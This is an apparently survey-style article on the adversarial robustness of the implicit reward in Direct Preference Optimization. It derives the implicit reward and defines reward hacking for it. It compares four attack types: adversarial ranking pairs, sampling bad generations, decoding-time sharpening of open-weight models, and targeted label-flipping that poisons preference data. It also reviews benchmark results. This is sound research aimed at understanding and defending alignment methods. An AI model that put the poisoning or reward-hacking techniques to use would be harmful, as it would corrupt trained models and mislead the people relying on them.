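# Adversarial robustness when the reward exists only inside the policy

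## How a policy comes to contain a reward

Direct alignment methods train a language model on human preferences without first building a separate model to score its answers. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A system is adversarially robust if it still works when someone searches for inputs that break it. When a separate model scores the answers, an attacker can search for a bad answer that gets a high score. DPO trains no such model, but the mathematics behind it still gives every answer a score, computed from the trained language model's own probabilities. It is much less obvious what an attack on that score would be.

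In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and it generates a response by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. A frozen copy of that starting model, called the reference model π_ref, is kept for comparison.

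### Learning from comparisons

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser). One dataset in the DPO experiments, from the AI company Anthropic, holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two machine-written replies and a label for the one a person preferred. People only compare the replies and don't rate how good each one is. Researchers use comparisons because they are often easier to collect than expertly written answers.

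To get from comparisons to scores, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has some hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a person picking one response over another depends on the gap between their rewards:

p(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

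This model is a strong simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between rewards matters, and it doesn't matter who labels the data. Real data often violate these assumptions. For example, the model cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The formula also leaves the level of the reward undetermined. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change the predicted choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. The undetermined level also makes DPO possible.

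### The two-stage method

The older recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After supervised fine-tuning it has two stages.

In the first stage, developers fit an explicit reward model. They typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the result to minimise

−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

averaged over the preference pairs. This is logistic regression on reward differences: the loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. The fit is never perfect. When Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries, it matched the human choice on about 71% of the validation pairs.

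In the second stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from the policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which the reward model scores unreliably. It can also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

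### From the reward to the policy and back

DPO gets rid of the second stage by solving it on paper. For a single prompt, writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

average over y from π of [ r(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns maximising into minimising. The reward term can then move inside the logarithm, which leaves this quantity to minimise:

average over y from π of log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

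That is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum repairs this. Call the sum Z(x) and the repaired distribution π_r:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_r. Its probabilities are those of the reference model, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to one. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the policy from the reference model.

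Nobody can compute this policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log[ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β·log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β·log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which contains no reward model:

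−log σ( β·log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β·log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

It has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] where the reward used to be. That expression is the implicit reward.

For example, suppose a prompt x has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, the reference model gives each a 50% chance, and β is 1. The best policy then writes A about 73% of the time and B about 27%. The implicit rewards are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z(x), which is about 0.62, so the gap between them is still exactly 1.

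Each training step on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters, since a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate. They also proved that the change of variables costs no generality. If two reward functions differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, they predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, and every such group of functions contains exactly one that a policy and a reference model can express as a scaled log-ratio. (The proof needs a reference model that gives every response some probability.)

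Substituting the implicit reward into the formula for the best policy turns exp(r/β) into π/π_ref. The reference model then cancels, Z(x) equals 1, and the result is π. Any policy is therefore the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, however well or badly it was trained. Direct alignment thus removes a gap that can exist in the two-stage method, where the policy can fall short of the optimum for its reward model under the same penalty.

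### The same form with other losses

The equivalence with RLHF holds for optimal solutions, but training on finite data can behave quite differently. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) described the case where one response wins every comparison it appears in. The Bradley-Terry model can fit a certain win only with an infinite reward gap, so the DPO solution gives the loser zero probability for any β. In a toy problem with three consistently ordered responses, DPO put all its probability on the winner at every β they tried. They argue that RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward models underfit such data, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

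Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one. A third method, Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), stops widening the gap once it is large enough. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts all of these methods in one form. Let u be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The methods then differ only in the function they apply to u.

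| Method | Loss | Once the chosen response is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−u)) | A wider gap still lowers the loss, by less and less |
| IPO | (u − 1)² | The loss rises again beyond u = 1 and pulls the gap back |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − u) | The loss is zero beyond u = 1 and the pair has no further effect |

The table simplifies the history slightly. In the original IPO loss, the target log-ratio gap is 1/(2β) rather than the 1/β used here, a difference of scale. The SLiC loss differs more from the original. Zhao and colleagues' loss compares plain log-probabilities, without a reference model, and adds a separate term that rewards the policy for keeping a high probability on a target answer. Later comparisons generally use the log-ratio version, and only that version trains the implicit reward as defined here.

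### Two ways of computing a score

An explicit reward model and an implicit one can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, isolate what is left. The explicit model reads the whole prompt and response and condenses them into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers h(x,y). Its score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

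r(x,y) = v·h(x,y)

where v is a list of learned weights. The implicit score comes from the probabilities of the actual tokens. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before, so the log-ratio splits into a sum:

r(x,y) = Σ_t β·log[ π(y_t|x, y_1…y_(t−1)) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_1…y_(t−1)) ]

In standard RLHF, the explicit reward arrives only at the last token, while the implicit reward accumulates token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO can be understood as learning a reward for every token, although its labels apply to whole responses.

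This makes the implicit score depend directly on wording. If two paraphrases have nearly the same hidden representation, an explicit model must give them nearly the same score. An implicit model adds up different token probabilities for each paraphrase, so the totals can differ.

The implicit reward measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model, so the policy may be unlikely to write a response with a high reward. For example, with β = 0.1, a response with probability e^(−40) under the policy and e^(−60) under the reference model has a reward of 2. Another response, with probability e^(−10) under both, has a reward of 0, though the policy is e^30 times more likely to produce it.

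The implicit reward changes as the policy trains. In the standard two-stage method, the reward model is fixed while the policy trains against it, but every update to a directly aligned policy also updates its reward. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of per-token rewards over a training run and found that their ordering gradually approached the final one, though the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints only partly overlapped with the top fifth at the end. Once training stops, the policy and its reference model form a fixed scorer, and *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it can serve as a reward function.

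### Testing a scorer that stands alone

An explicit reward model is separate from any policy, so researchers can test it on its own. The simplest measure is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. An adversarial test uses pairs selected or built to make the reward model score the worse response higher. The more of these pairs it ranks correctly, the more robust it is by this standard.

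A more demanding test is to train a policy against the reward model. The reward model's score keeps rising, but the responses eventually get worse according to a gold judge, which is a better measure of true quality, such as human raters or a larger reward model. This is called overoptimization, and a robust reward model is one that delays it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the two usual explanations. The policy keeps producing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and some of these responses are poor but still score well. The reward model may also have learned accidental correlations instead of what people actually wanted. The KL penalty alone has not prevented the decline.

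Both tests need some adjustment to fit a directly aligned policy. The policy's implicit reward can rank adversarial pairs, but a mistake there may concern a response that the policy would almost never write. There is also no fixed reward model to train a fresh policy against. Someone could freeze the implicit reward and use it as one, but the policy that supplied it is already that reward's optimum. Rafailov and colleagues call reward hacking "not well-defined" for these methods, although they find that too much direct alignment also makes responses worse. The original DPO paper had already left open what overoptimization would look like without a separate reward model. The same uncertainty applies to attacks. When one network both writes the answers and supplies their scores, it is unclear whether ranking a pair wrongly counts as a failure of robustness, or only writing something bad does.

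## What could count as an attack when the reward and the policy are one model

A directly aligned policy is already the best policy for its own implicit reward, so further search cannot find a better one. This result is mathematically sound, but it does not establish that nothing could count as an attack.

### The case that there is nothing to hack

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state the result as a lemma. Write r̂(x,y) for the implicit reward, and let π be any policy that gives zero probability to whatever the reference model rules out. Then no rival policy ρ beats π on the usual penalised objective. The size of the shortfall is easy to work out, because the reference model's probabilities cancel:

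average over y from ρ of r̂(x,y) − β·KL(ρ‖π_ref) = −β·KL(ρ‖π)

The right-hand side is zero when ρ is π itself and negative otherwise.

Setting ρ equal to π gives an identity:

average over y from π of r̂(x,y) = β·KL(π‖π_ref)

This also follows from the definitions of the two quantities. For a given β, a plot of average implicit reward against KL divergence is therefore a straight line for every policy, good or bad. In ordinary overoptimization, the warning sign is a reward that rises while a gold judge's score falls. Here the reward rises automatically because it measures how far the policy has drifted, whether towards better answers or gibberish.

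A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, a gold judge gives them marks between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. (All the arithmetic on this example is illustrative and comes from no experiment.)

| Response | Gold judge's mark | Reference model π_ref | Policy π | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.015 |
| B (mediocre) | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.27 | −0.037 |
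| C (bad) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.110 |

The average implicit reward of the policy's responses is 0.0042, and the KL divergence is 0.042, exactly ten times as much. The reference model's own responses average −0.0040, which is −β times the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π).

The gap between those two averages is an instance of a more general theorem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy for any reward scores higher than the reference model by exactly β times the sum of the two KL divergences between them. So even with an explicit reward model, the gain at the optimum measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. The PPO policies in the paper's experiments fell well short of that optimum, so their rewards carried some information about how well the optimiser had worked, which a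 directly aligned policy's average reward does not.

Averaging over the chosen responses in the dataset doesn't help either. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those responses first, so Rafailov and colleagues treat them as approximate samples from it. The average log-ratio on these responses is then roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which tends to fall as training proceeds. A developer could see the implicit reward rise on the policy's own responses and fall on the chosen ones, mostly because the policy is moving away from the reference model. If reward hacking means raising a reward at the expense of quality, this is a good reason to accept that it is "not well-defined" here.

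### What that argument leaves out

The lemma holds for every policy, so a policy's optimality under its own implicit reward is reassuring only if that reward is right. A policy trained on preference data with every label reversed prefers worse answers, but it is still the exact optimum of its own implicit reward.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core", and that this is often misunderstood. The reward DPO learns can fit the human comparisons badly, just as an explicit reward can.

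*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that applies unchanged when the reward comes from the policy. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if moving from one policy in the set to another can raise one reward and lower the other. In the example, shifting one percentage point of probability from B to C raises the average implicit reward by about 0.0015 and lowers the average mark by 0.005. The implicit reward and the gold judge's marks are therefore hackable.

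This definition counters the claim that there is nothing to hack, but practically every learned reward is hackable under it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they order every policy identically or one of them is constant. They also make no assumption about the path optimisation takes, so the definition doesn't establish whether optimisation would ever reach the bad policy.

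A useful definition of attack also has to specify who makes the change and how much they can change. Researchers seldom argue explicitly for one definition, but their experiments test four different ones.

| What researchers test | What the attacker controls | What they measure | When the policy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of adversarial pairs | The responses in a pair | The share of pairs in which the better response has the higher implicit reward | A worse response scores at least as high as a better one |
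| Sampled generations | The prompt, or nothing at all | How often the policy's own responses are plainly bad | The policy writes a plainly bad response that preference training made more likely |
| Time to degradation | The amount of further optimisation | Judged quality at each training step or KL divergence | Quality peaks early and then falls |
| Corrupted preference data | A limited share of the training pairs | The loss of quality, or of ranking margin, compared with clean training | The loss exceeds a tolerance that the tester sets beforehand |

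### Ranking a bad response above a good one

In a pair test, the attacker looks for two responses to the same prompt that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order, without changing either model. Only the sign of the reward difference matters, so the value of β does not affect the result.

Under the example policy, C has the highest implicit reward of the three because training tripled its probability. The implicit reward orders A and B correctly but gets both pairs involving C wrong, for a ranking accuracy of one in three. An attacker who picks only pairs with C can lower that to zero. The errors are small, though. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 0.094 between C and A means that a person would choose C about 52% of the time, but ranking accuracy counts this near-tie as a complete mistake.

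The result also depends on having the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models under perturbed conditions, includes DPO-trained models among its scorers. When the reference model is unavailable, it sets π_ref(y|x) to 1 for every response, which leaves only the policy's own probability. In the example, those probabilities are 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03, and they rank all three pairs correctly, whereas the implicit reward computed with the reference model ranks only one correctly. The policy's probability is a different function from the implicit reward, so a perfect result on it is no evidence that the implicit reward is sound.

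C is also rare. A mistake about a rare response is easier to dismiss if the policy only answers questions. It matters more when people use the implicit reward to label new preference data, because its mistakes then spread to whatever trains on those labels. Lamparth and colleagues also prove limits on what can be learned about a trained policy from fixed pairs, which is relevant to benchmarks for reward models.

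### Getting the policy to write something bad

The alternative is to ignore the scores and read what the policy writes. For a prompt x, testers use sampling to estimate the total probability that the policy gives to plainly bad responses. If an attacker can choose the prompt, the relevant measure is the highest such probability over all the prompts available to them.

A degenerate generation must also be a response that preference training made more likely. This condition separates the damage done by training from faults that the policy inherited. The implicit reward r̂(x,y) is positive exactly when π(y|x) exceeds π_ref(y|x), so a bad response that the policy writes is a degenerate generation if its implicit reward is positive, regardless of how it ranks against other responses.

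C meets the condition, but a tester may well miss it. Because C has a probability of 0.03, twenty independent samples will all miss it about 54% of the time (0.97 to the power of 20). A tester would need 99 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small clean sample is weak evidence that a widely used model is safe, since a service that received this prompt a million times would send out C roughly 30,000 times.

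Pair tests and sampling can disagree in both directions. Suppose C had a probability of one in a billion under the reference model and three in a billion under the policy. Its implicit reward would still be 0.110 and it would still fail the pair test, but the policy would almost never write it. Now suppose that on another prompt, training raises the probability of a bad response from 28% to 30% and that of a good one from 60% to 70%. The implicit rewards are 0.007 and 0.015, so the pair test passes even though the policy writes the bad response 30% of the time.

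Training can raise the probability of a bad response without anyone intending it, because preference data provide little information about responses that appear in no pair.

### Optimising the same reward harder

The claim that no better policy remains to be found holds for one strength of penalty only. Someone could freeze the implicit reward and optimise it under a weaker penalty, β/λ in place of β, with λ greater than 1. The best policy then multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(λ·r̂/β), which is simply the probability ratio raised to the power λ:

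π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ]^λ / (the sum of the numerator over all responses)

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived this formula to try different penalties without retraining. It returns the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained policy at λ = 1. Values above 1 move further in the direction of training. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by λ at a fixed β has the same effect. The formula amounts to mixing the two models as π_ref^(1−λ)·π^λ, the form *DeRaDiff* (2026) uses for diffusion models.

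Applied to the example, with the original implicit reward held fixed, it gives:

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average implicit reward | KL from the reference model | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | −0.004 | 0 | 0.795 |
| 1 | 70% | 27% | 3% | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.835 |
| 2 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.832 |
| 3 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.029 | 0.58 | 0.752 |
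| 6 | 17% | 0.5% | 82% | 0.093 | 3.40 | 0.173 |

The table shows the familiar pattern of overoptimization, in which the frozen reward keeps rising while the average mark improves slightly and then collapses. The identity between average reward and KL divergence no longer holds beyond λ = 1, because the reward belongs to a different policy from the one writing the responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show more generally that the loss from optimising an imperfect reward instead of the true one grows as the reward's error grows and as the penalty shrinks.

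The table also shows why the ranking mistake matters after all. As λ increases without limit, all the probability ends up on the response with the highest implicit reward, however rare it was initially. A rarer response just needs a larger λ to overtake the others. C overtakes A at about λ = 4.3. If C's probability under the reference model were one in a billion, and training still tripled it, C would overtake A at about λ = 21.

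One could say the policy has failed once quality peaks, which here happens between λ = 1 and λ = 2. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a stricter test. They first require the reward to be a reasonable proxy, meaning that it correlates with true quality over the behaviour of some base policy. This rules out cases such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They then define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that makes true quality lower than the base policy's, so mediocre results that still beat the base policy don't count.

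This definition was developed for rewards that are separate from the policy, but it also applies here if we treat the reference model as the base policy and the implicit reward as the proxy. Over the reference model's responses, the example's implicit reward has a correlation of 0.74 with the gold judge's marks, so it looks like a decent proxy. At λ = 2, the average mark has passed its peak but is still above the reference model's 0.795, so there is no hacking yet by this standard. At λ = 3 there is hacking, and the correlation over that policy's responses is −0.75.

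Liu and colleagues tried the formula on real models, including Zephyr-7b, a chat model that its developers trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the reference model gave instructions, while the trained policy warned against it. At λ = 10 the warning remained, but the text was losing coherence, with words running together. In a summarisation task, where the policy had trained against an explicit reward model, a stronger language model acting as judge preferred the output at some settings above λ = 1 to that of the original policy, so moderate sharpening can evidently help before it does harm. In a third task, rewriting arguments in natural prose, the policy at λ = 5 copied the arguments word for word and added stray text.

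The Zephyr result is only suggestive, because some of the incoherence at λ = 10 could come from an approximation. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time. In the summarisation task, they checked this approximation against models retrained with weaker penalties and found close agreement even above λ = 1, but those models had not been trained with direct alignment. The method is still easy to use as an attack, because it needs no training. It needs only the outputs of both models at each token, and the developers of many open-weight models publish both models.

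Further DPO training is different because the implicit reward changes along with the policy, so there is no frozen score to compare with the judge's verdict. Researchers instead track quality against training steps or KL divergence to see how far the policy can go before it gets worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a typical decline under DPO as a collapse onto a narrow set of safe but not very useful responses. A tester who looks only for offensive or nonsensical text would miss this failure.

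### Changing the training pairs

The last kind of attacker alters the preference data before training starts. Any definition of this attack has to limit how much of the data they can alter, since someone who can reverse every label can make any method learn the opposite of what people wanted.

The example policy could have come from such an attack. Suppose the training data contain 2,000 comparisons. Only 42 involve C, all against A, and people preferred A every time. An exact DPO fit to these data would push C's probability to zero. Now suppose an attacker reverses 22 of those 42 labels, changing 1.1% of the dataset. C then wins 52.4% of its comparisons with A, and an exact fit gives C an implicit reward about 0.095 higher than A's, almost the same gap as in the example.

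Random errors are much less dangerous here. Reversing 22 of the 2,000 labels at random would on average reverse fewer than one of the 42 that matter. Even if every A–C label had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, A would still win most of the comparisons. A method that holds up well against noise can therefore still do badly against someone who chooses which labels to reverse.

How damage is measured matters too. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) compares the policy trained on noisy data with an ideal one and measures how much the implicit reward's margin between better and worse responses shrinks. It averages this over uncorrupted pairs sampled from the supervised fine-tuned model. In the example, only about 2% of such pairs would contain C, so a targeted attack on C could leave the average almost unchanged.

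Other work limits the attacker by distance instead of by a count of labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) considers the worst data distribution within a fixed divergence of the observed one, and likens it to an adversary. It finds that the best reward under this worst case has the same log-ratio form as DPO's implicit reward, and concludes that DPO already resists pointwise noise, meaning poor individual responses. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), however, describes DPO as vulnerable to noise in its data. Both can be right if they mean different kinds of noise, since a low-quality response is a different error from a reversed label. The later paper also warns that if the worst case is too broad, training guards against data that would never occur in practice, which can slow improvement on the data the model actually sees.

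## Testing the implicit reward as a ranker of held-out and reworded pairs

Ranking is the easiest of the four kinds of test to run on a directly aligned policy, because benchmarks for explicit reward models work on it almost unchanged. A ranking benchmark needs only two scores per prompt, one for the better response and one for the worse, and both can be computed from the policy and its reference model. Developers also use the implicit reward to rank responses when they label new preference pairs. So there is a good case for holding it to the same standard as an ordinary reward model.

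Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, built RewardBench, which measures ranking accuracy on chat, safety and reasoning. Random guessing gets 50%. The benchmark scores a DPO policy by its implicit reward. They note that an explicit reward model must still be used to train another model, whereas a DPO policy is already the model people will use, so its rankings on safety prompts give a quick check of its likely behaviour.

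Some DPO policies do well by this measure. On ordinary chat pairs, the largest Tulu 2 DPO model, with 70 billion parameters, got 97.5% right. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the explicit reward model with the best overall score, got 96.9%. On a harder section of trick questions and subtly wrong answers, the DPO model got only 60.5% right, compared with 76.8% for ArmoRM.

DPO policies did worst on test sets from older preference datasets. Among the twenty best open models, DPO policies scored 48% to 56% on these sets, about the level of guessing, while explicit classifiers scored 71% to 75%. Some of the classifiers had an advantage because they had trained on data from the same sources, but Starling-RM-34B had not and still scored 71.4%. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the limits of these older test sets need more research.

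The hard section also contains adversarial pairs, most of which come from LLMBar, a dataset built to fool language models acting as judges. Typically the worse response looks polished but answers a slightly different prompt. The table gives ranking accuracy for four models.

| Model | Kind of score | Answers a similar prompt | Answers a similar prompt written by GPT-4 | Unhelpful GPT-4 answer | Hand-made pairs |
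|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 67.9% | 77.2% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | Explicit | 48.5% | 43.5% | 53.2% | 43.5% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | Implicit | 71.6% | 25.0% | 51.1% | 47.8% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Implicit | 80.6% | 57.6% | 51.1% | 67.4% |

UltraRM-13B and Tulu-2-DPO-13B have almost the same average accuracy on the hard section, 58.6% and 58.3%, but they fail on different pairs. The Tulu model is far better when the worse response answers a neighbouring prompt from the dataset. When GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring prompt, the Tulu model ranks the wrong answer higher three times out of four, which is much worse than guessing. The overall average hides this weakness. The pairs were designed against judges in general, so the results don't show how far a tailored attack could lower either model's accuracy.

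### The reference model and the length of the response

An explicit reward model is a single file, but an implicit reward needs two models, and the second has to be the right one. Suppose a tester uses the original pretrained model in place of the fine-tuned model from which DPO started. Call it π_wrong. The score then becomes

log[π(y|x)/π_wrong(y|x)] = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + log[π_ref(y|x)/π_wrong(y|x)]

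The first term measures what preference training changed, and the second measures what supervised fine-tuning had already changed. The second term is unrelated to the preference pairs and can easily be larger, since fine-tuning can turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions.

Leaving out the reference model causes a different problem. Lambert and colleagues score DPO models only when the reference is available, but the later benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and *Reward Auditor* both set π_ref to 1 when it is missing. This leaves the policy's log-probability for the whole response, which falls with every token because each token's probability is below 1.

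At realistic response lengths, a test without the reference model mostly measures which response is shorter. RM-Bench contains each chat answer in several versions, and its correct answers average 40 tokens when concise and 351 when detailed. If the policy's log-probability averaged −1 per token, a concise answer of average length would score −40 and a detailed one −351. A difference in quality is unlikely to offset that 311-point gap.

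Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most but not all of this penalty. Suppose training has raised the probability of a typical token by 1%, which adds about 0.01 to its log-ratio. The concise answer now scores 0.4 and the detailed one 3.5. If the detailed answer contains a factual error that lowers its score by 2 points, it still wins by 1.1. If training had instead lowered the probability of typical tokens by 1%, the concise answer would win by about 3.1 even without the error. A small, uniform drift thus becomes a preference for long or short responses, depending on whether training raised or lowered the probability of typical tokens.

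An explicit reward model has no such sum because it computes its score from one hidden representation, but it can still learn to favour length. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the explicit model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version with the same mistake got 4.66.

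Dropping the reference after training also differs from training without one. Razin and colleagues trained a scorer on plain log-probabilities, so that the loss directly widened the gap between log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). This scorer succeeded and failed in broadly the same pattern as the standard implicit reward, so the reference term is unlikely to be the main reason why implicit and explicit scores behave differently.

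### Same data, same starting model

The cleanest way to compare the two kinds of score is to train both from the same language model on the same pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three preference datasets. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others.

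On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, which is nearly even. On the other datasets it won more than 90%, but usually by a small margin. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Another dataset can differ in many ways at once, so they also changed one thing at a time, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of people. To change the responses, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, replaced the answers with new ones from two Llama 3 models, and had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each new pair. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests. The change of responses matters more to developers who use the implicit reward as a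 labeller, because a policy in training keeps writing responses that its original data did not contain. In a small trial of such repeated training, labelling with the explicit reward produced the better policy.

Razin and colleagues tested which kinds of change in the data reduce ranking accuracy. They trained both kinds of scorer from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, once on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and once on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions. Both kinds fitted the training data about equally well, at over 99% accuracy, so a difference on new data could not come from one having learned less. For the reworded chat test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased every response with as little overlap in wording as possible, or translated it into French or Spanish. The table gives average ranking accuracy.

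| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat pairs | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

They conclude that the implicit reward generalizes worse than the explicit one to new wording, but as well or better to new subjects. The fifth row strongly supports the first claim. The two scorers were equally good on familiar maths pairs, but on maths pairs from another benchmark the implicit one fell to chance while the explicit one stayed almost perfect.

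The chat results are weaker evidence. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points (from 75.2% to 68.7%) and the implicit one's by 6.7 (from 64.6% to 57.9%). Translation into French lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit one's by only 3.0. The explicit model remained more accurate because its accuracy was higher to begin with. Razin and colleagues reply that new chat pairs resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words, so they also attribute the gap on new pairs to a failure to handle changed wording. That is plausible, but it means that the chat experiment mainly shows that the implicit reward is less accurate, not that its accuracy falls more steeply.

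The implicit reward's good results on new subjects also depend on a few datasets. For the models trained on chat, most of its lead comes from one set of maths pairs, where it scored 73.7% and the explicit model scored 51.3%. On another set of maths pairs the two were level. For the models trained on maths, both scorers were below 50% on every version of the chat test, and the implicit reward's slightly higher average comes entirely from code, where it led by 74.0% to 60.4%.

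Lin and colleagues found that explicit and implicit models did about equally well on held-out pairs from the training dataset, while in the UltraFeedback experiment the explicit model did better in every such comparison. The training schedules may explain this difference. Lin and colleagues trained the explicit models for one epoch and the implicit ones for two. Razin and colleagues trained for five epochs on a small sample, until the scorers had almost memorised it, and this would probably do more harm to a scorer that relies on wording. Varying β and the learning rate did not change their results much.

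### A test with almost nothing but wording

Razin and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in a smaller experiment. They used 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". After training, they tested the scorers on the original responses and on paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

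Both kinds of scorer ranked the original responses perfectly, on old and new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards got about 2% right. These figures are averages over four language models and three training runs each.

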